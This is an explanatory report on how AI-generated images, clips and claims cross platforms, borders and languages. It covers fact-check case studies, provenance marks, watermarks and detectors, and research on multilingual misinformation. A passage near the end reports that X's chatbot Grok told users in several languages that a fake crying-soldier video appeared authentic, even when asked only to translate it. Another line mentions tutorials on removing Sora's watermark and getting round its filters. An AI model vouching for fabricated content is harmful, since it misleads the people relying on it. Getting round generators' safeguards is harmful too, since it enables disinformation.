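# How AI-generated content crosses borders and languages as it spreads

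## What counts as crossing a border or a language

AI-generated content is any image, video, sound recording or text that a generative AI system has produced or substantially altered, whether or not it is meant to deceive. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a study of how 40 social media platforms handle such material, uses the term in a similarly broad sense that includes work people and software made together.

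Much of this content circulates on social media, where audiences span many countries and languages. A person may make a video in one country, a stranger may upload a copy in a second, and viewers in a third may take it for news footage. Along the way, people can add subtitles, a dubbed voice or a new caption. Laws, platform rules and technical marks don't reach as far. A law binds people within a jurisdiction, a platform's notice appears only on that platform, and a mark inside a file may be lost in the next upload.

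Few studies have followed AI-generated items from country to country. Most evidence about individual clips comes from fact-checkers, who start with a misleading post and search backwards for older copies. The oldest copy a search engine finds may not be the first, and fact-checkers select clips that somebody has already presented as real. Fact-checks are therefore good evidence of how a clip can travel, but not of how often clips do.

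### Items and claims

On 5 October 2026 an account on X posted a video of a large ship vanishing under an enormous wave. The poster wondered in the caption how people had ever managed to cross "this ocean with medieval technology". A reporter for Lead Stories, an American fact-checking site, ran a reverse image search for its *Fact Check* (2026) on the clip and found that copies had been online since at least March. An account devoted to AI had posted one on Instagram on 14 March, with an AI label and a caption stating that the footage was AI-generated. The caption also claimed 8.9 million views within a day, which suggests that the clip was circulating before that upload. Nobody has identified the clip's maker.

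An *item* is one particular image, clip or text, and a *claim* is an assertion that people attach to it. The ship clip is one item that has had at least two claims attached to it. On Instagram, the claim was that the storm was a simulation, which was true. On X, the post implied that the sea really looks like this, through a joke caption that only works if the footage is real. A fact-checker who examined only the caption would find no false statement about the video to correct.

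Sometimes a claim circulates before the AI-generated content that illustrates it. During riots in Paris on 17 October 2026, Dominique Rizet, a police and justice consultant for the French news channel BFMTV, told viewers he had just read a police message reporting that attackers had robbed a couple aged 80 at the Place de la République and left them almost naked. A day later, an English-language account on X repeated the story with a picture of the scene. Lead Stories traced the picture to OpenAI's image tools in its *Fact Check* (2026), and the British fact-checking charity Full Fact also concluded in *Photo of elderly French couple ‘stripped and robbed’ during riots is AI* (2026) that it was AI-made. The robbery itself remained unconfirmed. Whether it happened is a separate question from whether the picture is real.

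People can also attach the claim to an item months after it was posted. In July 2025 a YouTube channel with more than 200,000 subscribers posted a ten-second clip of an erupting volcano. The channel's description said that all its videos were AI-made, fictional and for entertainment. Much AI-generated content is similarly harmless and openly artificial, and Gao and colleagues cite research in which generative tools lowered the barrier for new creators and drew people further into online communities. On 23 November 2025, the Hayli Gubbi volcano in Ethiopia erupted for the first time in almost 12,000 years. *AI-generated footage falsely linked to Ethiopian volcanic eruption*, a fact-check by the French news agency AFP, reports that users then shared the clip as footage of that eruption, with captions in Thai, English, Hindi and Arabic.

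In July, the clip could not have misrepresented an eruption, because none had happened. It became misleading only after it left the channel whose description explained it and was given a claim that its maker could not have foreseen. The false copy carried the words "for representation only", but they were in English, and a reader of the Thai caption may well have overlooked them.

### Copies and crossings

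Users spread an item by reposting or re-uploading it. A *repost* shares the original post inside a platform, so the first uploader's name, caption and label stay attached. A *re-upload* puts a new copy of the file online with no link to the first. The ship clip's AI label on Instagram did not carry over to X. The clip must have been re-uploaded there, since Instagram's share button does not create posts on X.

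That move was a *platform crossing*, in which an item reaches the audience of another platform. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) describes a second case, a video about Gordon's Bay, a South African seaside town. An earlier version on TikTok carried the platform's notice that it contained AI-generated media, but a post on Threads presented the scene as real waves hitting the town. A crossing like this could happen entirely within South Africa and among speakers of one language.

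A *border crossing* occurs when an item or claim reaches an audience in another country, and a *language crossing* when it reaches an audience that uses another language. Either can happen alone. A 17-year-old in Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso, used AI to make a video in which an invented journalist in Paris described a coup d'état led by an unnamed colonel. Nichol reported for the British broadcaster LBC that, according to President Macron, an African president saw the video on Facebook and contacted him, worried that France had suffered a coup. French is widely used in both Burkina Faso and France, so the clip could probably cross the border without translation. Unusually, the maker's location is also public. In Arab News' *Burkinabe teen behind viral French ‘coup’ video has no regrets*, the teenager described using the clip to advertise lessons in making AI content, at about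 10 euros an hour.

Content can also cross a language without crossing a border, though none of these cases is an example. This would happen if someone in the United States added Spanish subtitles to an English clip for Spanish-speaking neighbours.

A language crossing does not require a translator either. Annie Lab's *Viral ‘new car on fire’ video during firecrackers celebration* (2026), a fact check by a project at the University of Hong Kong, examines a ten-second clip of a silver SUV bursting into flames beside a ring of firecrackers. The uploader posted it on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, on 23 February 2026 and declared it AI-generated. By the end of the month it had drawn thousands of likes and shares on X and Instagram, where some users questioned the safety of this Chinese "custom". An Indian fact-checking organisation later examined it too. The background voices speak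 Mandarin, but viewers can follow the clip without understanding them, and it reached a new country and audience in its original language.

When an item's meaning depends on speech, someone has to alter the item so that speakers of other languages can understand it. In a January 2026 analysis for the German-Austrian Digital Media Observatory, GADMO (2026), AFP examined more than 70 accounts that shared AI-made videos of supposed soldiers in the war in Ukraine. The soldiers often speak Russian, but subtitles make the videos understandable to other audiences, and AFP found the material in posts in languages from Greek to Polish. To share the volcano clip in another language, users only had to write a new caption with the claim translated, and the images stayed the same.

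### The places one clip involves

A single clip can involve five places: where its maker lives, where the AI tool's company is based, where the uploader is, where the platform is based, and where the viewer is. For the ship clip, most of these are unknown. The maker has not been identified. Hive Moderation, a commercial detection service, pointed to Seedance 2, a video generator from the Chinese company ByteDance, as the probable source. If that is right, the tool provider is Chinese, but the maker could have used the tool from another country. The two known uploaders are identified only by account names, with no country given. The platforms, Instagram and X, are American. The viewers could be anywhere, though both captions are in English. The evidence shows that the clip moved between platforms and makes it very likely that it crossed a border, but doesn't show which one.

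The Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and Threads, had more information in a case from the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran. Its *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* concerns a Facebook video of shattered buildings, with English text presenting it as live footage from the Israeli city of Haifa. The user who posted it was in the Philippines, and a very similar clip had originated on TikTok. The post drew more than 700,000 views. This case adds a sixth place, the one where the video was supposedly filmed. Unlike most other viewers, people in Haifa could see the city's actual condition for themselves.

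A rule or technical safeguard usually applies at only one of these places. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires providers of generative tools to mark synthetic output, while California's transparency law will add duties for large platforms from January 2027. A duty on the tool provider applies when content is created, and by itself it doesn't bind a stranger who posts an unmarked copy six months later. A request that uploaders declare AI content depends on the honesty of each new uploader. Geoblocking works at the viewer's end, hiding a post from users in certain locations but leaving it online for everyone else.

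### Labels, marks and detectors

A *platform label* is a notice the platform shows to tell viewers that a post is AI-generated. Gao and colleagues describe labelling as the most widely known of the newer approaches to such content. The label is attached to the post, not the file, so a re-upload starts without one. Posts get labels in different ways. On Douyin, the notice under the burning car was an author's declaration. On Meta's platforms at the time of the Haifa decision, the uploader could disclose the use of AI, Meta's software could find standard markers in a still image, or, in the most serious cases, policy staff could add a "High Risk" label after review. The software did not detect markers in video or audio. The person who posted the Haifa clip did not disclose the use of AI and no reviewer examined it, so viewers saw no label.

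*Provenance metadata* is signed information, stored with a file, about how someone made and edited it. The main industry standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose records are called Content Credentials. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), explains that a camera or an AI tool attaches a record called a manifest to the file and adds a digital signature. Any later tampering with the record breaks the signature, which a viewer's software can detect. Older kinds of metadata, such as the Exif data in a photograph, have no such protection, and anyone can edit them. Even a valid signature shows only who vouches for the file, not that the content is true. The record is also tied to the exact bytes of the file, so re-encoding the file or taking a screenshot is enough to lose it.

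An *invisible watermark* is a pattern of slight changes to pixels or sound that people do not notice. An encoder adds the pattern, and a matching decoder recovers it later, often as a short identifier that leads to a fuller record. The decoder's owner may keep it private, license it to trusted parties or open it to the public. Google DeepMind's SynthID has a public reader, and Lead Stories used it to find a watermark in the picture of the Paris couple. SynthID watermarks appear in output from the tools of Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao. Somebody must embed the watermark before the item is released, so the absence of one does not show that a picture is genuine.

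A *fingerprint* is a short code that software computes from the content, without adding anything to the file, and compares with codes in a database. A "hard" fingerprint matches only exact copies. A "soft" one is computed from a simplified version of the image or sound, so a small edit leaves the code the same or nearly the same. According to Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, fingerprints have the advantage over watermarks that they also work for material already in an archive, but every search risks a match with the wrong item, and the risk grows with the database. A match shows that two files are versions of one another, but whether they are AI-generated has to come from what the database records about the registered file. X could have recognised the ship clip this way only if it had access to a database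 in which somebody had registered an earlier copy.

Fingerprints are one tool for *copy-matching*, which means recognising an item or a claim as a version of one that somebody has already checked. To match claims, the software must compare meanings, sometimes across languages. For example, the Thai and Hindi captions on the volcano clip have no letters in common.

A *detector* is software that estimates from the content alone whether an item is AI-generated. It needs nothing from the maker, the tool provider or the uploader, so Lead Stories could run two detectors on a clip of unknown origin. Hive Moderation rated the ship video 81.1% likely to be AI-generated, and Sightengine gave 99% for a single still from it. These figures are the programs' own confidence, not how often they are right, and the gap between them means little because one program judged the video and the other a still. People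 also look for flaws by eye. Annie Lab noticed that the clock in the corner of the car video ran up to 39 seconds and jumped back to 30, and that the firecrackers lay intact in their circle after the explosion. The strongest evidence in the ship case is the Instagram copy from March, with its label and candid caption, which an image search was enough to find.

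## How often claims cross from one language to another

In *Lost in translation*, Quelle, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared 264,487 fact-checks in 95 languages to estimate how often claims cross from one language to another. They estimated that 10.26% of claims had been fact-checked more than once, and found that 32.26% of those repeated claims appeared in more than one language, which works out to about 3 in every 100 claims.

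The study covered misinformation of every kind, and most of its data probably come from before AI video became realistic. The figure is therefore a baseline, and applying it to AI clips is an inference. The team also treated a fact-check as a sign that a claim was spreading, so if fact-checkers wrote about the same rumour in Spanish and Polish, the team assumed it had reached speakers of both languages.

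### Recognising the same claim in two languages

The team described its method in a preprint of the article, *Lost in Translation Multilingual Misinformation & Its Evolution* (Quelle, Cheng and colleagues, 2023). The collection was slightly smaller then, at 251,590 fact-checks. It came from a public Google feed and the websites of organisations that have signed the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) code. The team kept only the text describing each claim, removed stock phrases such as "Fact-Check:", deleted duplicates and used Google Translate to identify the language.

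They then had software turn every claim into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list can be pictured as an arrow, and the similarity of two claims is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and |a| is the length of the first arrow. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. The team used a model called LaBSE, which covers 109 languages. Its developers trained it partly by hiding words in both a sentence and its translation and training the model to predict them, so that the two sentences end up with similar lists. Software can therefore compare a Thai claim with a Hindi one without translating either.

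The team linked any two claims with a similarity score above 0.875, then grouped all the fact-checks connected by a chain of links. For example, if a Spanish claim matches a Portuguese one at 0.90 and the Portuguese one matches a French one at 0.88, all three belong to one group, even if the Spanish and French claims score only 0.84 against each other. A claim with no links counts as checked once.

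Similarity has no natural cut-off for grouping fact-checks, so the team tried several. A cut-off of 0.75 gave loose groups averaging 6.12 fact-checks, and 0.95 gave tight ones averaging 2.1. The groups were furthest apart at 0.875, where they averaged 2.52. Human coders then read the least similar pair in each of 100 randomly chosen groups and judged that 7 of the pairs did not belong together. Since these were the worst matches in their groups, the error rate for ordinary pairs should be lower.

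That check could catch false matches but not missed ones, which are probably more frequent in languages with little digital text. Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues (2021) found in *Claim Matching Beyond English to Scale Global Fact-Checking* that embedding quality was uneven between well-resourced and poorly resourced languages, and they trained a model that outperformed LaBSE in all their tests. The missed matches probably make the published count of language crossings too low.

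The cut-off matters much more. In the preprint, 32.4% of fact-checks had at least one match at a cut-off of 0.8, but only 7.1% did at 0.9, so the published 10.26% depends heavily on the cut-off used. If about a third of repeated claims crossed languages at every cut-off, the 3 in 100 would become roughly 10 in 100 at 0.8 and 2 in 100 at 0.9. The lower cut-off would also include more pairs of claims that are similar but not the same.

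### What the 3 in 100 counts

*Lost in translation* puts repeated claims at 10.26% of the total, or "more than 27,000 claims". These "claims" must be fact-checks, since 10.26% of the 264,487 fact-checks is about 27,100. Two fact-checks of one rumour therefore count as two. The preprint's figures are consistent with this. Its 8,362 groups average 2.52 fact-checks each, or about 21,000 in total, which is also the number of repeated claims it reports.

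The second share, 32.26%, is less clear, because it could be a share of fact-checks or of groups. Out of 1,000 fact-checks, about 103 have a match. If 32.26% is a share of those fact-checks, about 33 of the 1,000, or 3.3%, concern a claim that appeared in several languages. At the preprint's average group size, the 103 fact-checks form about 41 groups. If 32.26% is a share of groups, about 13 of them span several languages. The other 897 fact-checks each cover a separate claim, so there are about 938 distinct claims, of which about 1.4% appeared in several languages.

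The share that crosses languages is about 3 in 100 for fact-checks and probably between 1 and 2 in 100 for distinct rumours. The larger figure is useful to a fact-checking organisation that wants to know how much of its work a colleague elsewhere may already have done. The smaller one is closer to how often a false claim moves between languages, although both count only the crossings that fact-checkers recorded.

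### Language and culture as barriers

To judge whether a third of repeated claims crossing languages is many or few, the team compared the real groups of fact-checks with what would appear if language made no difference. They kept every link between fact-checks and assigned languages at random, in proportion to the overall mix. If 40% of fact-checks were in English and the rest were spread thinly over dozens of languages, for example, two randomly chosen fact-checks would both be in English 16% of the time and would rarely share any other language, so most groups would be multilingual. The real groups were in a single language significantly more often than the random ones, which means claims cross languages far less freely than they would without a barrier.

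When claims crossed languages, they tended to move between related ones. In their published article, Quelle and colleagues found that spread favoured the same language or language family. Their preprint reports that 80.7% of the claims that appeared in several languages stayed within one family, but this is weaker evidence. The families come from Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages, whose Indo-European family includes English, Spanish, Russian and Hindi, so a claim that moved from English to Hindi could count as staying in the family. Fact-checkers also work mostly in Indo-European languages, so a high share would be likely even if claims moved at random.

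Older research offers an explanation in the theory of *cultural proximity*, which holds that people prefer content close to them in place, language and culture. The preprint cites studies, some by Hale, which found that audiences mostly read and watch in their preferred languages, that Wikipedia's language editions vary widely in content, and that only a small percentage of users write in more than one language. Those few multilingual users matter because they can understand a post in one language and pass it on in another.

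Claims about some subjects cross between languages more often than claims about others. The team translated all claims into English and compared the words in multilingual groups of claims with those in single-language groups. "Pfizer" was 2.86 times as frequent in the multilingual groups, while "law" and "government" were about half as frequent and "Brazil" a quarter as frequent. People in many countries were interested in the same vaccine, but people outside Brazil had little reason to be interested in a claim about a Brazilian law.

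"Gandhi", "Rahul" and "Delhi" are also near the top of the multilingual list. India has many languages and many fact-checkers, and a rumour about an Indian politician can pass from Hindi to Tamil without leaving the country. The Google feed also relies heavily on Indian fact-checkers. *The perils and promises of fact-checking with large language models* found that eight websites supplied 73% of the feed's fact-checks, and the three largest, Factly, Fact Crescendo and Youturn, are all Indian. Some of the measured language crossings therefore probably happened within India.

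The method of Quelle and colleagues also misses claims that cross a border without changing language. *Understanding and Countering Dis/Misinformation from a Multilingual and Minority Language Perspective* (Erdocia and Walsh, 2026) describes how Ireland, which shares a language with Britain and the United States, takes in false claims from both without any delay for translation. Irish users adapted the "great replacement" conspiracy theory into a "great plantation", and accounts run from abroad posed as Irish during the Dublin riots of 2023, all in English. If fact-checkers in Dublin and New York wrote about the same claim, the method would record a repeated claim in one language. The same would happen to a rumour that spread from Mexico to Argentina. The published figures don't give the share of claims that cross a border, and the two errors would skew an estimate of it in opposite directions.

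### When the barrier gives way

During the pandemic, claims that recurred seem to have usually crossed from one language to another. *The False COVID-19 Narratives That Keep Being Debunked* (2021) found 1,070 fact-checks in an IFCN database of pandemic fact-checks that dealt with a claim another fact-checker had already debunked. For most of these, no debunking of the same claim existed in the same language. By contrast, about two thirds of the repeated claims that Quelle and colleagues studied stayed in one language.

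The gap between the two collections can't be attributed to the pandemic alone, because the database covered one subject of worldwide interest and drew on fact-checkers in many countries, both of which would raise the share of claims that crossed languages. The gap still shows that an average over all subjects can be far off for a particular one. In how often they cross languages, AI-generated clips of wars, storms and eruptions are more like vaccine rumours than rumours about a Brazilian law. A faked recording of a candidate for mayor would be closer to the rumours about the law.

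Claims can cross between unrelated languages. In *A cross-lingual analysis on the spread of misinformation*, Lai, Toriumi and Yoshida (2023) tracked false claims on Twitter, in English and Japanese, that the drug ivermectin was an effective treatment for Covid-19. The English misinformation was highly popular with Japanese users, who often found it and shared it widely before English-speaking users did. This contradicts the usual assumption that a claim becomes popular in English before it spreads to other languages. Some Japanese users were evidently looking for English material on the subject.

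After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, pro-Russian misinformation was also unexpectedly popular in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, in Korean, according to *A multilingual analysis of pro Russian misinformation on Twitter*. It spread well beyond the English and Russian communities that researchers usually study. Both studies chose subjects with a worldwide audience and one platform that was popular in Japan, so they can't show how often unrelated languages exchange claims. They do show that claims people already want to read can spread between distant languages.

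### People who carry claims across

*Multilingual Misinformation Pathways in Ethiopia* (Aynalem, 2026) examines how claims cross between languages and who carries them. It traces 55 episodes in which a claim moved between Amharic, Afaan Oromo, Tigrinya and Somali on public Telegram channels, Facebook pages and YouTube channels. It also draws on interviews with 37 people, including channel administrators, journalists and religious leaders. Because the study included only claims that appeared in at least two of the languages or showed clear signs of translation, it cannot be used to estimate how often claims cross.

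Much of the movement depended on a fairly small number of people whom Aynalem calls *bridge actors*. They belong to more than one language community, choose claims that seem worth sharing, translate them, and add their own credibility to them. Some felt that others would hold them responsible for what they chose to translate. A moderator of a Somali-language channel said, "If I do not translate, it stays in other channels." Several administrators said they delayed translating claims they suspected were weak. Bridge actors can therefore also hold claims back, and a count of successful crossings does not include those cases.

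Of about 125 posts that Aynalem collected, 76 were screenshots of text or reposts of such screenshots. Viewers took the images as proof that somebody had written the words, even when they could not read the original or find its source.

Aynalem had about 125 posts for 55 episodes, little more than two each on average, so the longer routes he describes, from Telegram to Facebook to media abroad and back, rest heavily on interviews. Interviewees who run channels may remember the dramatic cases best. The study also included a survey experiment on corrections, but its 45 respondents, divided among four language communities and several kinds of message, were too few to support firm conclusions.

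### How claims change on the way

*Lost in translation* also reports that claims drift over time and change more when they move between languages. In the preprint, the team measured this by finding the two least similar claims in each group and the shortest chain of links between them, then testing whether the two claims differed more when the chain passed through more languages.

Claims changed slightly more when they crossed languages. Each extra link in the chain lowered the similarity between the claims at its two ends by 0.0625, and each extra language lowered it by a further 0.002, about a thirtieth as much. Part of the language effect could come from the embeddings, since a model seldom represents a sentence and its exact translation identically. Time had a larger effect. Among claims in the same group that had no direct link, average similarity fell from 0.80 to 0.73 over a year.

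The Ethiopian evidence suggests that these scores miss some of the changes that matter most. Translators there often replaced a claim's time and place with a broad ethnic or political label. Others added that a foreign broadcaster or an unnamed expert had confirmed the story. Removing "in 2019" from a caption may hardly change its embedding, yet it can make an accurate caption false. The volcano clip lost its description in much the same way.

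Fact-checks are also an imperfect measure of drift because the team compared fact-checkers' summaries of claims, not the posts themselves. Two fact-checkers may word the same post differently, which exaggerates drift, or summarise two altered posts in the same way, which hides it. Quelle and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call for a study of the original posts, though platforms have since removed many of them.

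Claims are sometimes distorted more often in their original language than after they cross into others. *Risk Communication and Infodemic Misframing in Legionella spp. Environmental Surveillance* followed one figure, 50%, from tests for Legionella bacteria in hotels. Inspectors had picked those hotels because they had links to known cases of disease, so the figure was a poor guide to hotels in general. In Greek, the original language, 36 of 43 news items distorted it, compared with 5 of 12 in German and 4 of 22 in British coverage. This is one story, covered mostly by professional newsrooms, so it is thin evidence about anonymous social media accounts.

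### Crossings and delay

Fact-checkers took longer over claims that had crossed a language barrier, according to the preprint *Lost in translation*. Overall, 56% of linked pairs of matching fact-checks appeared within a week of each other, and 68% appeared within three weeks.

The delay has at least two possible causes. It may take time for someone to translate a claim, or the claim may arrive quickly but go unnoticed for a while by fact-checkers in the new language. The dates of fact-checks cannot separate the two, and they are a poor guide to the direction of travel. Dating the ivermectin claims by fact-checks alone would probably have made English seem to lead, since 86 of 181 IFCN organisations work in English, but Lai and colleagues saw the opposite order in the retweets. If slow checking is the main cause, audiences in the second language are exposed for longer without a correction,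 even when one already exists in another language. One journalist whom Aynalem interviewed described this experience, saying that "the rumor crosses before the correction is translated."

### How far the figures apply to AI-generated clips

A weakness of the preprint is that its data probably come mostly from March 2020 to March 2022, when hardly anyone could make a realistic video with AI. Its collection contains about 7,000 fact-checks a month from that period, against about 4,000 before and 1,000 after. The team limited its analysis to those two years, though the published percentages seem to cover the whole final collection. Translation and dubbing have since become cheap. Erdocia and Walsh describe how the pro-Russian Pravda network, which copies articles across dozens of languages, opened a site in Irish, although almost every Irish speaker also knows English. Fact-checkers came across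 the site through informal contacts, because nobody was monitoring Irish systematically.

Cheap translation should make crossings more frequent now than the published figures suggest, although the existence of a translated page, such as the Irish site, does not show that anyone read it. On the other hand, the pandemic gave the whole world one subject, so crossings may have been more common in 2020 to 2022 than they usually are for misinformation about ordinary life.

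The second weakness is that the data are text. A claim made entirely of words usually has to be translated, but a clip like that of the burning car does not, so the measured rate is probably too low for short clips with little speech. The method would also miss an item that users present as a different event in each country. If one set of users places an AI-generated flood in Spain and another places it in Pakistan, the same clip would appear as two unrelated claims. The method could also record a crossing when no AI-generated item has crossed, because people in two countries may generate separate pictures to illustrate the same rumour.

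Uneven fact-checking coverage mostly lowers the count of crossings, because a crossing registers only when fact-checkers in both languages write about the claim. If a rumour reaches speakers of ten languages and fact-checkers cover it in one, the study records no crossing. English has 86 IFCN organisations, Spanish 11 and French 10, and most languages have far fewer or none. According to the Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (2026), a worldwide count of projects, fact-checkers are active in 116 countries and 70 languages, and losses are continuing. The concentration in English also raises the share of repeated claims that appear to stay in one language, because several English-language organisations are likely to check the same claim.

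Other faults raise the count. Fact-checkers prefer claims that are already popular, and these are more likely to cross languages than posts that nobody checks. Some organisations publish the same fact-check in several languages. The team deleted near-identical entries from a single publisher, but only above a similarity of 0.95. A translated fact-check that scored between 0.875 and 0.95 would have stayed in the data and been counted as a claim that had crossed languages, even if only the fact-check had.

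The sizes of these errors are unknown, so they cannot simply be added up. For a wordless clip about an event watched worldwide, the missed crossings probably outweigh the false ones, and 3 in 100 is more likely too low than too high. For a rumour about a town council, it is probably too high. The figure is of little use for estimating how often AI-generated content as a whole crosses languages, because much of that content is harmless and never attracts a fact-checker.

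A better measurement would start with what people see. Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*, where they describe repeated fact-checks as only an indirect proxy for how common misinformation is. Their data come from Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok, X and YouTube in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain, in March and April 2025. For each platform in each country, they drew 500 posts at random, with more-viewed posts more likely to be selected, and professional fact-checkers judged every one, so the sample does not depend on which posts fact-checkers would have chosen to write about.

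The estimates depend on the keywords the team used to find posts, and that choice added more uncertainty than ordinary sampling error did. The team measured how much misinformation each audience saw but did not check whether a post in the Polish sample was a version of one in the Spanish sample. Matching posts across the four samples, by image as well as by text, would be a much more direct test of whether claims cross borders than any count of fact-checks.

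None of these studies follows an image or a video from one country to another. *Understanding global patterns of claim making and the influence of generative AI*, a project outline from the Center for Advanced Internet Studies in Germany, deals more directly with AI-generated content. A researcher there plans to use machine learning to search a collection of about 200,000 claims in 39 languages for those that AI produced or influenced, and to study how claims move between those languages. The plan concentrates on written signs of AI use, such as invented citations and statistics, which would be scarce in a silent video that gets a new caption in each country.

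## How a clip made in one place reaches audiences in another

Investigators have established who moved a few AI-generated clips across a border and what those people changed. Often a viewer copies a clip and adds a caption in another language. Increasingly, platforms translate the original post automatically. Sometimes the maker targets a foreign country from the start. Generative AI has transformed some of these routes and only made others cheaper.

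### Pictures that need no words

A picture that makes sense without words, like the volcano clip, needs at most a new caption to find an audience abroad. A joint investigation led by Maldita.es, a Spanish fact-checking organisation, and published by StopFake, a Ukrainian one, found that two AI-generated images went viral in 13 countries. The images supposedly showed British soldiers in Russian captivity after a NATO mission.

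The route is older than generative AI, which has changed what people can send abroad but not how they send it. The same investigators found Russian-language websites using photographs of a 2019 ceremony for 13 French soldiers who died in Mali as evidence of French deaths in Ukraine. Others reused a 2006 picture of British soldiers who died in Afghanistan. Anyone who recycles a photograph has to find one that roughly fits the claim, and a fact-checker who finds the original can show its true date and place. With an image generator, a person can make a picture that fits. That picture has no true date or place, so a fact-checker has to rely on finding an earlier copy, a watermark or a visible flaw.

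### Subtitles and the crying soldiers

The best-documented case of a clip that needed translating is a November 2025 video in which a young man with a Ukrainian flag on his uniform sleeve weeps and begs for help to avoid the front. He says he is 23 and doesn't want to die. *The Ukrainian soldier who cries* (Maldita.es, 2025) traces the clip's spread on X and notes that compulsory service in Ukraine begins at 25. The Italian fact-checking organisation Open had noticed that his helmet did not match the Ukrainian army's.

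The video traces back to a TikTok account that has since been deleted. According to Maldita.es, the account had posted similar videos, including one of a soldier crying blood. In GADMO's *Weeping soldiers, allegations of desertion* (2026), AFP traced a widely shared video of a crying soldier to the TikTok account @fantomoko, which held dozens of clips of weeping men in Ukrainian uniforms. Some had the visible watermark of Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator. The clip AFP traced is probably the same one, because the descriptions match, though AFP does not give the soldier's age.

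The identity and country of whoever made AFP's clip remain unknown. The face in it strongly resembles that of Vladimir Ivanov, a Russian streamer from St Petersburg, who neither confirmed nor clearly denied involvement. A face is poor evidence of who made a clip, because another fake soldier had the face of Alexei Gubanov, a Russian YouTuber in exile, who said publicly that it was not him. The tool doesn't reveal the maker's location either, because many people in Europe used workarounds to reach Sora 2 although OpenAI had not officially launched it there.

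AFP began seeing videos of this kind in early November, while Russian troops were besieging the Ukrainian city of Pokrovsk. The earliest posts Maldita.es found on X date from 2 November. By 5 November it had analysed 25 posts, some with the video and some only referring to it, and together they had more than five million views. Maldita.es counted 13 languages and named 11 of them, including Czech and Japanese. The Georgian organisation Myth Detector later found the clip in Georgian too.

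Two accounts drew about half of those views. One posts in Hungarian, and its version, which translated the soldier's words, had almost two million views. The other belongs to Venezuela News, a website that regularly shares Russian disinformation. Its Spanish post passed 710,000 views in two days. Venezuela News put its logo in the corner of the video, and the logo reappeared in later Spanish posts, especially those for Latin American audiences. The people who posted them had evidently copied the Venezuelan version, which came with an explanation in Spanish. In this way, one translation can reach speakers of a whole language, along with any errors the translator made.

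StopFake and its partners also found the clip in Venezuela, Colombia and Chile, where it reached people with a reason to care about it. Many Colombians have gone to fight for Ukraine, and 53 of the 72 soldiers' testimonials on Ukraine's recruitment website for foreigners came from Latin Americans. A video of a terrified recruit would mean more to a volunteer's family in Colombia than a dispute over Ukrainian domestic policy.

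On 5 November, three days after the first posts, Maldita.es found that 19 of the 25 posts had no visible Community Note, a correction that X users write and rate. Four of the five posts with the greatest impact had a note, compared with only two of the other 20. More notes may have appeared later, and the sample contains only posts that Maldita.es found.

X's chatbot, Grok, made matters worse by treating the video as genuine. Maldita.es collected more than 15 such answers in Spanish, Italian and English. One user had only asked whether Grok could translate the Venezuela News clip, and it replied that the video appeared authentic. Aynalem found that human translators in Ethiopia lend their own credibility to the claims they translate, and Grok's reply lent credibility to the clip in a similar way.

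AFP examined more than 70 accounts that posted in German, French, Polish and Slovak. It chose them because they had shared such videos and images, so the sample shows that the clips reached those languages but not how common they were there. TikTok told AFP that it had deleted accounts apparently behind the videos, some of which had more than 300,000 likes and several million views. Copies stayed up on other platforms.

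Generative AI contributed more to making the clip than to translating it. Before chatbots existed, a bilingual person could subtitle a few sentences of speech in minutes, so AI mainly saved that person time or let someone who knew no Russian do the job. Without a video generator, the maker would have needed an actor and a uniform for every new soldier.

### Who was behind the soldiers

Pro-Russian accounts spread the soldier videos, which served Russia's interests. One of these accounts was the Telegram channel Rezident, which poses as a Ukrainian insider. OpenMinds, an analysis firm, reported in January 2026 that the channel belonged to a group linked to the 85th centre of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Alice Lee of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, told AFP that videos on different platforms and in different languages were often remarkably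 similar. She thought their makers were aiming at an audience outside Russia, since Russians generally reach TikTok and YouTube through a VPN.

Lee also said there was no clear evidence of coordination, and that some makers might be trying to earn money on TikTok. Pablo Maristany de las Casas of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, saw pro-Russian or sympathetic accounts in many countries, but their activity did not necessarily look coordinated. Similar videos can come from people copying a successful formula, and AFP found Russian-language tutorials on removing Sora's watermark and getting round its filters. Pro-Ukrainian accounts have also posted AI clips, showing Russian soldiers complaining about their equipment.

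StopFake and its partners describe the clip of crying soldiers as part of a Kremlin effort to discourage foreign volunteers. Russian embassies and outlets did spread false stories about Colombian soldiers, but for this clip the investigators show only who amplified it. A channel with reported intelligence links can share a video that a stranger made for money. Proving state backing would require evidence that connects the maker to the state, such as payments, instructions or a shared account, and no one has published any for this clip.

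### New voices for old clips

A poster can also dub a clip into another language instead of subtitling it. *Explaining auto dubbing* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the software works, following a sequence that Amazon researchers set out in 2020. A speech recogniser first transcribes the original speech. A translation model then translates the transcript, with a limit on length because each new sentence must fit the time the speaker took. If a sentence took three seconds and the natural German version would last four, the system has to find shorter wording or speed up the voice. A speech synthesiser reads the translation aloud. Finally, the software separates the music and background noise from the original voice and mixes them with the new one. Some systems also redraw the speaker's mouth to match.

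Dubbing once took weeks and a large budget, according to the founders of Aloud, a Google project that in 2022 cut the work to minutes. ElevenLabs, a company that makes synthetic voices, released a dubbing tool for more than 20 languages in October 2023. Besides lowering the cost, voice cloning lets a person appear to speak a language they have never learned, whereas an ordinary dub replaces the speaker's voice with an actor's. With subtitles, a viewer who knows both languages can hear the original speech and notice a false translation, but a dub replaces that speech.

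There is less evidence that people dub deceptive AI clips than that they subtitle them. In the crying-soldier case, AFP and Maldita.es describe subtitles and translated text, not new voices. One possible reason is that the Russian speech helped foreign viewers believe the soldier was real, and a fluent German or Spanish voice would have weakened that effect.

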